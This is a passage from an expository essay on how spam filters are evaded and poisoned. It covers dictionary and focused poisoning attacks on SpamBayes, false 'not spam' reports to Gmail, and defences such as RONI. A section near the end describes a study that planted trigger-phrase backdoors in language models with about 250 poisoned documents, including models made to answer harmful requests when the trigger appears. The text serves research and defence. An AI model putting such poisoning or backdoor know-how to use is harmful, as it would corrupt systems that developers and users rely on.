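A filter can therefore still catch a message that a language model wrote, but language models make deliberate evasion cheaper. In the synonym attack, a program replaced words one at a time from a fixed list, whereas a language model can rewrite a whole email so that it still reads naturally. Afane and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models wrote personalised emails to more than 600 British members of Parliament for a fraction of a cent each. According to Kulal and colleagues, attackers have built models such as FraudGPT and WormGPT to automate the writing. By 2005, a program could already automate the search through test messages.

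Changes that help an email pass a filter may also make it less persuasive. Deadlines and large sums of money help filters recognise phishing, but senders include them to make people act. Afane and colleagues argue that a calm, professional email may work better because it makes recipients less suspicious. They did not test this on people, so their results show how many more emails got past the filters, but not how many more recipients would have fallen for them.

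## How senders corrupt the mail a filter learns from

Retraining is the usual answer to new campaigns and disguises, but spammers write some of the mail that a filter retrains on. A sender poisons a filter by tampering with the examples or labels it learns from. Unlike evasion, which changes a single message, poisoning changes the filter, so it can affect mail that the attacker had no part in.

A provider could reduce the risk by making its filter learn more slowly, but the filter would then miss more new spam. *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen's account of how Google filters mail, says that a phishing campaign can change hourly, so a filter must adapt quickly to a relatively small number of examples. A filter that adapts this quickly can also be changed by a few planted examples.

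### Poisoned messages and poisoned labels

An attacker can poison the messages a filter learns from or their labels. A poisoned message is correctly labeled, but the attacker chose its content to mislead the filter. A poisoned label is wrong, for example because the attacker reported spam as legitimate mail.

Suppose a spammer sends 200 extra messages to the mail server in the running example, each containing "thanks" and "meeting" but not "click" or "mortgage". Users correctly report them as spam, and the filter retrains on 1,200 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages.

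| Word | Spam messages containing it | Legitimate messages containing it | Old ratio | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click | 300 | 20 | 15 | 12.5 |
| mortgage | 100 | 5 | 20 | 16.7 |
| thanks | 250 | 400 | 1/8 | 0.52 |
| meeting | 210 | 150 | 1/15 | 1.17 |

"Meeting" used to be strong evidence that a message was legitimate, and it is now weak evidence of spam. With base odds of 1 and a threshold of 0.9, the spam probabilities change as follows.

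| Words present | Probability before | Probability after | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| thanks, meeting | 0.01 | 0.38 | inbox |
| click, thanks, meeting | 0.11 | 0.88 | inbox |
| click, meeting | 0.50 | 0.94 | spam |
| mortgage, thanks, meeting | 0.14 | 0.91 | spam |
| click, mortgage, thanks, meeting | 0.71 | 0.99 | spam |

The filter now quarantines a bank's note thanking a customer for a meeting about her mortgage. It barely lets through the colleague's note with a link to the meeting agenda, and would block that too after 250 attack messages instead of 200.

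Retraining catches the padded mortgage pitch in the last row, but it also makes the filter more likely to block legitimate mail. The attack may not be deliberate, because a spammer who pads messages only to get them delivered also raises the ratios for "thanks" and "meeting" once users report the spam.

A spammer can do damage with fewer messages by poisoning the labels. Suppose the spammer controls 50 accounts on the original server, sends each a new copy of the unpadded pitch and marks all 50 copies as "not spam". "Mortgage" now appears in 55 of 1,050 legitimate messages and "click" in 70, so their ratios fall to 1.9 and 4.5. The pitch's spam probability falls from 0.997 to just under 0.9, so the filter delivers the pitch to everyone.

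Fifty reports are enough because few legitimate messages contained either word before. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) notes that rare words are the easiest to manipulate, since their scores rest on little evidence. But they are less useful to an attacker who wants to block ordinary mail, because few future messages will contain them.

### An attack with a whole dictionary

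In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a word-counting filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes turns a word's ratio r into a score of r/(1 + r), so the score of "meeting" in the running example would rise from 0.06 to 0.54. It moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, combines the scores of the most informative words and labels the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

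The researchers assumed that an organisation trains one filter on everyone's mail and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly. They also assumed that the attacker can write the body of a message but not choose its headers, and that the organisation always labels the attack messages as spam. These are modest assumptions, because the messages really are spam, so careful labelling would not keep them out of the training set.

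Adding a word to an attack message raises that word's score without changing the scores of the message's other words. A higher word score never lowers the score of a message that contains the word. An attacker who doesn't know which words the victim's colleagues use should therefore include as many words as possible, up to a whole dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues tested this kind of attack on 10,000 messages from the 2005 TREC collection, half of them spam. They added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, each containing the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings found in real mail.

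The purpose of the attack is to make the filter so unreliable that people turn it off, rather than to help any particular spam message pass it. People would then see the attacker's advertisements, but also every other spammer's, so one spammer would pay for an attack that benefited all of them. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the known attacks on filters in use were mostly evasion.

The attack was also larger than the figure of 1% suggests. By the time the attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. In *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) used attack messages as long as ordinary spam, with words drawn at random according to their frequency in legitimate mail. They trained a naive Bayes filter on 8,000 legitimate and 7,977 spam messages from the same TREC collection.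 Its accuracy began to drop rapidly only after they added more than 20,000 attack messages, about two and a half times the number of real spam messages.

The two experiments used different filters, but message length probably explains much of the difference in their results. Limiting how many words the filter learns from each message would weaken the dictionary attack. Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers could adapt to a check on message size, but did not test this.

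### An attack on one expected message

A company could try to block a rival's bid for a contract by sending the customer spam that contains the names of the rival, its products and its staff. After the customer's filter trains on this spam, it is more likely to block the bid. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. It needs far fewer words than an attack that uses a whole dictionary, and the victim may not notice it, because most other mail still arrives.

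The researchers simulated the attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, using an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. When the attacker used 300 attack messages and correctly guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter's decision changed for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

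Partial knowledge is enough because the attack raises the scores of the guessed words a lot and lowers the scores of the others only slightly. The exact percentages are uncertain because, with 20 targets, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 30 percentage points.

### Defences and their costs

Nelson and colleagues tried removing harmful messages before training. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter with and without each candidate message and compares the mistakes on a separate set of 50 messages. It repeats this with five random samples. On average, each dictionary message made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in the set, while each ordinary spam message made it misclassify at most 4.4 more. A cut-off between those figures removed every dictionary message and no ordinary spam.

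The test was small, with 120 ordinary spam messages and filters trained on only 20 messages at a time. The method also requires ten rounds of training for each message it checks. It could not distinguish focused attacks from ordinary spam, because focused attacks affect a future message that is not in the test set. Miller and colleagues add that this kind of screening needs trustworthy labelled mail for comparison and is impractical if the attack messages were already in the first training set.

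Another defence resets the filter's thresholds. An attack that raises the scores of all mail may still leave spam scoring higher than legitimate mail, so Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half the training set and used the other half to choose new thresholds. Under the dictionary attack, this filter labelled no legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail. The user would still have to sort the spam by hand, although the researchers describe the defence as successful.

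Miller and colleagues instead let the filter describe spam with two sets of word frequencies. If a statistical test shows that the second set improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity, the filter discards the set whose messages mostly resemble legitimate mail. When the researchers added the attack during retraining, accuracy stayed at around 90% with up to 100,000 attack messages. This is far better than the undefended filter under a heavy attack, but still an error on about one message in ten. The method does not yet cover attackers who poison spam and legitimate mail together. It could also confuse an attack with an ordinary change in spam, although the researchers expect an attack to look more like legitimate mail.

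### How much tampering any learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much poisoning the best possible learner could withstand. In their model, each training example is genuine with probability 1 − β. Otherwise, an attacker who knows the correct rule, and has unlimited computing power, can supply any example at all. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε for every distribution unless

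β < ε / (1 + ε)

For an error of 1%, the malicious share must be below 0.99%, and for an error of 10%, it must be below 9.1%. The result covers almost any useful set of rules.

The proof uses two situations that look the same to the learner. Suppose that in one office, 1% of the spam is about lotteries and 1% of the legitimate mail is about raffles. In another office, the raffle messages are spam and the lottery messages are legitimate. All other mail is the same. An attacker supplies one in every 101 training examples, so a typical batch of 101 messages labelled spam looks like this:

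| Office | Genuine spam | Attacker's message | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery messages are spam | 99 other, 1 lottery | 1 raffle | 99 other, 1 lottery, 1 raffle |
| Raffle messages are spam | 99 other, 1 raffle | 1 lottery | 99 other, 1 lottery, 1 raffle |

The attacker does the same with the messages labelled legitimate. The learner then cannot work out from the training data which office it is in. If it chooses the wrong rule for either topic, it mislabels 1% of the spam or 1% of the legitimate mail. One in 101 is exactly ε/(1 + ε) when ε is 1%.

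Collecting more mail does not help, because the amount of malicious mail grows with it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* also shows that when the malicious share is Δ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension. Halving a small Δ therefore multiplies this minimum by up to four.

Random mistakes do much less harm than malicious ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many efficient methods can still reach any desired accuracy when each label has the same independent chance of being wrong, as long as that chance is clearly below one half. If the 3% of messages that Hotmail users misjudged were random errors like these, a learner could average them out. But if an attacker chose 3% of the examples, the attacker could make all of them support the same false conclusion,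 and no learner could guarantee an error below about 3.1%.

A learner that uses only spam is even more fragile. One planted message without "free" would make Valiant's algorithm drop the condition that spam contains "free". Kearns and Li show that such a learner, using rules built from these conditions on 1,000 words, can keep its error to 1% only if fewer than about one example in 100,000 is malicious.

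SpamBayes did much worse than the theoretical limit for learners that use both spam and legitimate mail. When an attacker controls 1% of the training set, the limit rules out an error below about 1%, but SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Kearns and Li also prove that a learner can keep its error below ε if β is less than ε/4, by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. At 1% control, the learner can therefore achieve an error slightly above 4% if some available rule is perfect and the sample is large enough. Finding the best rule may take too long to be practical, but such a learner counts each message only once, whereas in SpamBayes one message can change the scores of 90,000 words.

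### False reports to Gmail

Gmail users can click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". According to Taylor and colleagues, these clicks help train the filter's rules and calculate a reputation for each source of mail, so a false report can distort both.

Bursztein (2018), writing from Google's side in *Attacks against machine learning*, says that some of the most advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. His account is good evidence that spammers try to poison large filters, but he does not give the number of false reports or say whether more spam reached inboxes.

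Bursztein recommends limiting the share of training data that can come from any small group of users or network addresses. A limit of one report per account would not stop the spammer in the running example, whose 50 false reports came from 50 accounts. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers who used programs to create thousands of accounts and got people to solve the puzzles meant to stop such programs. A limit makes the attack harder, but it also reduces what the filter can learn from honest users who report a lot of spam.

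He also advises running a new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic and testing it on a trusted set of messages before deploying it. These checks can catch a large change in the filter's decisions but could easily miss a focused attack, for the same reason that RONI did.

Attackers can also corrupt filters that learn from public reports. Li and colleagues, who collected spam texts from social networks, point out that an attacker could post ordinary messages there and call them spam. The attacker could also add a distinctive mark to those messages so that the filter learns to block legitimate texts with that mark.

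*Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) describes the reverse, in which the attacker adds a trigger to 10% of the training spam and relabels that spam as legitimate. This is meant to create a backdoor, so that the filter delivers spam containing the trigger but treats other mail normally.

### Poisoning a language model

Developers train language models largely on public web pages, so anyone who publishes a page might influence a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many documents an attacker would need to poison one.

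Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack did not work reliably at any model size with 100 documents, but it worked at every size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

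This is consistent with Kearns and Li, whose limit concerns errors on ordinary cases. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so a model can have a backdoor and still do well on a normal test. The backdoor attacker wants the model to do well on such tests, whereas a dictionary attack works only if the filter misclassifies enough ordinary mail for people to notice.

The word-counting filter shows one way that the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share. If the training set were ten times larger, 200 attack messages would raise the ratio for "meeting" only to about 0.2, because many more legitimate messages would contain the word. But if an attacker put an invented word in 250 spam messages, its smoothed ratio would be at least 200, however much other mail there was, because no legitimate message would contain it. Clean text likewise provides almost no evidence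 against a trigger phrase. A language model doesn't simply count words, however, and Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may also offset the extra clean text by learning from fewer examples.

The researchers found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and with models fine-tuned to answer harmful requests only if a trigger was present. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

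Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their documents into the training data. This is easier for a spammer, because a filter that learns from reported spam trains on whatever its users report.

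## When senders' adaptation defeats a filter and when it does not

Ordinary drift in spam does not depend on filters. The playing-card campaign of 2003, for example, would have faded whatever filters people used. But spammers put "thanks" and "meeting" into a mortgage pitch only because a filter treats those words as signs of legitimate mail. This kind of change makes the distribution of mail depend on the filter.

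Spammers' adaptation makes a new filter hard to test. Last month's spam is a sample of what spammers send to get past last month's filter. A new filter may catch 99% of it and do much worse after a week in use, because spammers have no reason to adapt to the filter until it launches. Collecting more of last month's mail would not reveal the problem.

### When a disguise pays

Suppose a filter blocks a spammer's pitch, and the spammer is considering a disguise. Finding one that works costs F. The spammer can then deliver N million messages before the filter relearns. Each million would bring in v without the disguise, but the disguise puts off a share s of the buyers and adds a cost of c per million messages. The disguise is worthwhile if

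N × ((1 − s)v − c) > F

A spammer's response therefore defeats a filter when four conditions hold together:

- the features that the filter measures are cheap to change, so c is small
- the sale survives the change, so s is small
- the spammer can see which messages get through, so F is small
- the spammer can send a lot of mail before the filter relearns, so N is large.

Here is an invented case in which a million delivered messages bring in $100. Each row after the first changes one number.

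| Case | Share of buyers lost | Extra cost per million | Cost of finding the disguise | Millions delivered | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 50% | $5 | $500 | 40 | $1,300 |
| Features are expensive to change | 50% | $45 | $500 | 40 | −$300 |
| The disguise spoils the pitch | 90% | $5 | $500 | 40 | −$300 |
| Results are hard to see | 50% | $5 | $5,000 | 40 | −$3,200 |
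| The filter relearns quickly | 50% | $5 | $500 | 5 | −$275 |

An operator can make the disguise unprofitable by changing any one of these numbers enough. The spammer also has to pay for a new disguise each time the filter learns the old one.

A filter can't distinguish spam from legitimate mail when the features it measures have the same joint distribution in both. More generally, the share of spam a filter catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.3 and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter can catch at most 30.1% of spam. If the distance is 0, it can catch at most 0.1%, and retraining on more mail can't help, although measuring a new feature might.

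It is hard for a spammer to match legitimate mail exactly and still sell something. In the running example, only 0.5% of legitimate messages contain "mortgage", so to match that share a spammer would have to leave the word out of 199 pitches in every 200. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, argue more generally that a spam email identical to a legitimate one in every way would lose its message. They are right, but a filter doesn't measure everything. A spammer can write "have a look at this" with a new link, matching ordinary mail on every word, and put the sales pitch on the linked page.

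### A filter that anticipates the disguise

An operator who can predict a disguise does not have to wait for it. Dalvi and colleagues, whose attacker looks for the cheapest changes that get a message through, also built a filter that expects this attacker. For each incoming message, the filter estimates how often spammers would send it:

1. It identifies the original spam messages that the attacker would have turned into this one.
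2. It adds up the probabilities of those originals in untouched spam.
3. It adds the message's own probability in untouched spam if the attacker would have left the message alone, either because it already gets through or because every disguise costs too much.
4. It uses the total as the message's probability in spam. The probability in legitimate mail stays the same, because the attacker cannot alter that mail.

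The ordinary filter delivers the mortgage pitch padded with "thanks" and "meeting", at odds of 2.5 to 1 that it is spam. An attacker with the costs in the earlier example would add "thanks" and "meeting", where missing, to every spam message containing "click" and "mortgage". If words occur independently, 3% of spam contains both sales words, so after padding 3% contains all four. Only 0.0006% of legitimate mail does. A filter that accounts for the padding therefore puts the odds at 5,000 to 1 and blocks the pitch.

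Searching through every possible original would take too long, but Dalvi and colleagues found that in practice it was enough to count those that differ from the message in one feature. With that shortcut, the odds for the padded pitch are about 300 to 1, still far above the threshold of 9 to 1.

They tested the filter on Ling-Spam, with its 481 spam messages, against the three attacks described earlier.

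| Attack | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter | Legitimate messages blocked, ordinary and anticipating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 2 and 0 |
| Added words, limited by length | 477 | 94 | 2 and 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 and 1 |

The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when nobody attacked it, so anticipating attacks removed essentially all the benefit senders got from adding words, though less of the benefit they got from synonyms. When the researchers raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate message from 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for missing a spam message, the anticipating filter missed 164 spam messages with added words and 229 with synonyms.

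These results show how well the defence works when the operator's assumptions about the attacker are correct. The filter used the attacker's actual penalty for each change and actual gain from a delivered message, while the attacker assumed that the filter was ordinary. Dalvi and colleagues left the effect of wrong assumptions to future work. They also assumed that nobody had poisoned the training mail.

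The defence can fail if the operator guesses wrong about how spammers alter their messages. If the operator believes that spammers only replace words and never add them, the filter finds no original messages that a spammer could have turned into the padded pitch. The odds stay at 2.5 to 1, and the pitch reaches the inbox.

The filter can also rely too heavily on spammers using a disguise. It is built on the assumption that no spammer would send the plain pitch with just "click" and "mortgage", so it classifies such a message as legitimate. This helps genuine messages that happen to look like undisguised spam, and Dalvi and colleagues say this is why false positives fell. But spam from a careless sender who didn't disguise it would get through too. Their published results do not include a test of the anticipating filter on unaltered spam.

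Benfield and colleagues address a related mistake, preparing for an attacker who is too powerful. They use embeddings to measure how similar an altered email remains to the original, with a maximum score of 1. In their example, a fake security warning that they reworded with near-synonyms got past a small classifier and had a similarity of 0.992. A string of meaningless letters met the attacker's mathematical goal even better, but it would be useless as spam, and its similarity was only 0.735. Training against an attacker who must stay above a limit such as 0.9 rules out the meaningless string, and the researchers report that this gave better classifiers on average than training against an unrestricted attacker. The operator still has to guess the right limit, because nobody normally has the earlier drafts of a spam email to compare it with.

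### Whether retraining ever settles

In the Ling-Spam test, the filter adapted last. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels, but it did better than ordinary naive Bayes in every round.

The alternation came from the padding words. In one round the attacker added the words that most strongly suggested legitimate mail. Those words then became common in spam, so the retrained model stopped counting them as evidence of legitimate mail, and the attacker switched to others. Once spam no longer contained the original words, the next model counted them as evidence again.

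This situation is a case of performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. A model is performatively stable if no other settings would do better on the data that results from using the model. Retraining a stable filter on the mail that arrives once it is in use therefore gives the same filter. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible loss once people have responded to it.

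A filter with one setting can illustrate when retraining reaches a stable point. The setting, θ, is the filter's estimate of the average number of sales words in a spam message, and the filter penalises sales words more heavily when θ is higher. Spammers use 10 sales words per message when θ is 0, and the sensitivity is the number they remove for each one-point rise in θ. Retraining sets θ to the average in the latest spam.

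| Sensitivity | Estimate in successive rounds | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.3, 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 0, 10, 1, 9.1, 1.8, 8.4 | 5.3, slowly |
| 1.5 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10 | never |
| 1.5, training on the last two rounds together | 0, 10, 5, 1.3, 5.3, 5.1 | 4, slowly |

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for settling. It uses three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity, the most that the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model.
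- β describes how smooth the loss is. It limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change.
- γ is the least rate at which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point.

Retraining settles at a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Suppose two filters' settings differ by a distance Δ. The mail sent in response to them differs by at most εΔ, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεΔ. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the settings that minimise those losses differ by at most (εβ/γ)Δ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two filters closer together. In the example, β and γ are equal, so the sensitivity ε must be below 1.

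Above that limit, retraining may or may not settle. Perdomo and colleagues used data on 18,357 real people to simulate a lender that repeatedly retrained its credit model while loan applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features. Retraining settled within a few rounds at small sensitivities but not at large ones. Only the sensitivity of 0.01 met the theorem's condition, so retraining seems to have settled in some cases that the theorem does not cover. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, repeats that there is no guarantee if any of the assumptions fails.

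An operator could try to meet the condition by raising γ, for example with a penalty on large settings. In the example with a sensitivity of 1.5, adding a penalty as strong as the squared error makes the estimate settle at 2.9. But the average spam then contains 5.7 sales words, about twice the estimate.

Keeping older mail may be better. The last row of the table settles because each new estimate uses two rounds of spam. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found that training on data from earlier rounds reaches a stable point for a broader class of problems, and often faster. Older data could also help with the alternating padding words. Suppose all spam contains "thanks" in one round and 5% of it does in the next, while 40% of legitimate mail contains it in both. Over the two rounds together, "thanks" is about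 1.3 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, so adding it no longer makes a message look legitimate.

A stable filter can still be a bad one. If spam matches legitimate mail on every measured feature, retraining produces the same useless filter each time. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which the only stable point is the worst available model, and retraining converges to it whenever the sensitivity ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal settings are close when the sensitivity is low enough, but it may not be that low when spammers rewrite their messages to suit the filter.

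### Results from 2026

A spam filter's threshold breaks the condition in another way. Suppose θ is now the filter's estimate of the share of spam that contains a certain word. If the estimate is one half or more, the filter blocks the word and every spammer drops it, so the true share is 0. If the estimate is lower, every spammer uses the word and the true share is 1. No single estimate is stable, and retraining makes the estimate alternate between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that the assumption of a smooth response is false whenever people act on a threshold, as doctors do when they treat patients above a certain risk.

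Even with a smooth response, stable points can be very hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, the problem becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. So no efficient method is likely to exist for all such problems. With one setting, the stable point is easy to calculate. At a sensitivity of 1.5, for example, the estimate must equal 10 minus 1.5 times itself, which gives 4. The difficulty comes from having many settings that affect one another, as the word weights in a filter do.

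*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) avoids both problems by choosing among several models at random. This mixture is stable if no single model would do better, on average, on the data people produce in response to the mixture. Online learning methods whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight produce a stable mixture however people respond. The mixture consists of the models the method used along the way.

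In the threshold example, the operator could use an estimate of one half for half the mail and an estimate just below one half for the rest. Half the spam would then contain the word, and no single estimate would fit that spam better. The mixture is stable, but the filter has learned nothing that helps it predict whether the next spam message will contain the word.

Finding a mixture can require trying many models, because the operator has to use each one and watch how senders respond. Farina and Perdomo reduced the number of models to roughly d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of settings and ε is now the permitted gap from perfect stability. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. For a filter with 1,000 word weights and a gap of 0.001, the formula gives about 6,900 models, ignoring constants and smaller factors, which would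 take 19 years at one new model a day. Real spammers may be easier to predict than the worst case.

Spam also violates a more basic assumption made by Perdomo and colleagues, that the same model always produces the same distribution of data. When spammers adopted invisible characters in February 2026, their response to an unchanged filter changed within a day. The theory is most useful for explaining why retraining oscillates and why older mail can help, but it gives no reason to expect a spam filter to reach a final version.

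### Relying on what is expensive to fake

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) instead proposes setting the standard too high to be worth a cheat's while to reach. In its game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier. A player called Contestant can then change his features to get a favourable decision, at a cost both players know. Jury wants to classify him by his original features. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he changes his features only if it costs less than 2.

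Suppose a filter gives every sender a score, raising the score by one point costs 1, and being accepted is worth 2. Legitimate senders start at 5 or more, and spammers at 4 or less. If the filter accepts scores of 5 and above, any spammer who starts above 3 can profitably pay to get in. If the filter requires 6, even a spammer at 4 would have to pay 2, so no spammer gains by paying. The filter then classifies everyone correctly, but legitimate senders who start below 6 have to pay up to 1 to get through.

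Perdomo and colleagues treat this game as a special case of performative prediction in which a known cost determines how people respond. Jury looks for the optimal classifier, whereas the goal of retraining is a stable one. Dalvi and colleagues also use the attacker's costs in their filter, but they assume that legitimate senders change nothing. That is realistic for a colleague writing about lunch, who would not adapt to a higher standard and would be blocked. A company that sends newsletters has more reason to change its messages to meet the new standard.

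Hardt and colleagues proved that a near-optimal classifier is easy to compute for *separable* costs, where the cost of a change is a number that depends only on the new features minus one that depends only on the old features, or zero if the difference is negative. For general costs, even a good approximation cannot be computed efficiently unless a widely held belief in computer science is false. Anagnostides and colleagues add that it can be hard to find a classifier that no single change of label would improve.

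The researchers tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to 15 features:

| Cost to the spammer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Cheap to increase | number of words, number of different words, capital letters, reviews posted |
| Costly to increase | number of followers, ratio of followers to accounts followed |
| Costly to reduce | web links, phone numbers, email addresses, rating of the place reviewed |

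Most of these features are technically easy to change, but a spammer who removes a phone number, for example, loses customers who would have called, and the costs reflect that loss. The method beat a standard linear classifier once spammers did even a small amount of gaming, including when the researchers deliberately gave it inaccurate costs. This shows that the costs can be somewhat wrong, but because the gaming was simulated, it doesn't show that real spammers behave as the model assumes.

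If spammers can't see the filter's decisions, a disguise is harder to find. But Hardt and colleagues note that information leaks and that outsiders can learn a classifier from its decisions, as Lowd and Meek's attacker did with test messages. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that hiding a classifier can also increase its mistakes. In their model, people who can't see the current classifier respond to a weighted average of past ones. The operator then sees the altered features but can't tell what the original features were, which makes learning harder.

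Spammers who respond to an old filter can be harder to learn from than spammers who know the current one. In the worst case, the learner makes k times as many mistakes, where k is the largest number of different originals that people could alter to look the same. In other cases, the factor depends on how much older classifiers count. If each classifier counts for 90% as much as the next newer one, the factor is 10. These limits apply to learners that make no random choices, and they assume that some fixed rule would classify everyone correctly. They do not show that a mail provider should publish its filter, since publishing would also save spammers the work of testing it.

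Speed can also change who responds to whom. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a setting where both sides learn over time. If the operator updates the classifier faster than the people being classified adapt, they in effect move first and the operator responds to them. The paper finds that this reversal of the usual order can benefit both sides. A fast spam filter operator can treat each new disguise as fixed while learning to catch it. The operator then does not have to anticipate disguises, but does need quick and honest reports from users.

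Much of the evidence on how quickly senders adapt comes from simulations. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026), for example, uses a real spam collection but simulates the manipulation, with five settings for the number of rounds per deployment. Such tests can compare defences under controlled conditions, but they can't replace measurements of how quickly real spammers change.

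### What a spammer can afford

In a second essay, Graham (2002) argued that filters could end spam by making it unprofitable. He cited a spammer who charged $22,000 to send a message to 250 million addresses, or $88 per million. At a response rate of 15 per million, the advertiser was paying almost $6 per response. If filters cut responses by a factor of 100, the same mailing would be worth $220, and Graham doubted that this would cover the spammer's costs.

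The last few percentage points of recall greatly affect a spammer's revenue. A filter that catches 95% of spam cuts revenue by a factor of 20, and one that catches 99.5% cuts it by a factor of 200. But spammers can still make a smaller profit if sending is cheap enough. At 95% recall, a million messages would still bring in $4.40, so a spammer who could send them for $1 would have a reason to send more.

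A filter reduces spammers' revenue only if the people who buy from them have it. Suppose 90% of users have a filter that catches 99% of spam. If buyers are spread evenly among all users, revenue falls to about 11% of its old level. If half the buyers are among the 10% without a filter, it falls only to about 51%. Graham therefore urged large email companies to give everyone a filter trained on all users' mail, instead of expecting each user to train one.

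This advice conflicts with another of his arguments. He thought padding would fail because the most innocent words, such as the names of a person's friends, differ for each recipient. He also pointed out that random neutral words don't affect a filter that uses only the 15 strongest pieces of evidence. Both arguments work best for personal filters. A shared filter protects the likely buyers, but spammers can use the same innocent words on everyone. Lowd and Meek's attack, which succeeded against filters trained on many Hotmail users' messages, supports this concern.

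Graham expected filters to depend increasingly on message headers and links, which spammers cannot break up or misspell as freely as words. He suggested that a filter could follow an unfamiliar link and examine the page, or check a shared list of domains that other filters had reported. A spammer who moves the sales pitch to a web page would then have to disguise the page too.

Sender authentication makes it harder for spammers to exploit another domain's good reputation. The owner of a domain publishes information that lets a receiving server check whether a message really came from that domain. A spammer can still register a domain and authenticate every message from it, so authentication does not show that anyone wants the message. But it lets a provider keep a reliable record of the mail each domain sends and use that record to judge the domain's reputation.

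Reputation makes spam more expensive by shortening a domain's useful life. Suppose a domain costs $10. If a spammer can send 10 million messages from it before providers start blocking it, the domain adds $1 to the cost of each million messages. If they block it after 100,000, it adds $100 per million, more than the $88 that the spammer in Graham's example charged. By contrast, a spammer can add a word such as "thanks" for free, however often the filter relearns.

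Spammers can steal a reputation instead of building one. A message from a hijacked account at a real company passes authentication and benefits from the company's record. New domains have no record, and a provider that blocks them all also blocks new businesses, while one that accepts them all lets spammers keep buying more. Reputation therefore works best when providers also limit how much mail a new source can send before it has a history.

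### The forecast of 2002

In *The War On Spam*, Bowers writes that he was wrong to predict, about four years earlier, that statistical filters would eventually fail. His 2002 article had called them the last line of defence and argued that unwanted mail would bury everyone once they failed. He quotes a user who had switched off his employer's SpamAssassin-based filter because the statistical filter in his own mail program worked better.

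Bowers still doubted that filters could survive well-chosen poisoning, but he thought spammers were not capable of it, because anyone clever enough to defeat the filters could find better-paid, legal work. The most advanced attacks he had seen padded messages with random words and phrases from Shakespeare.

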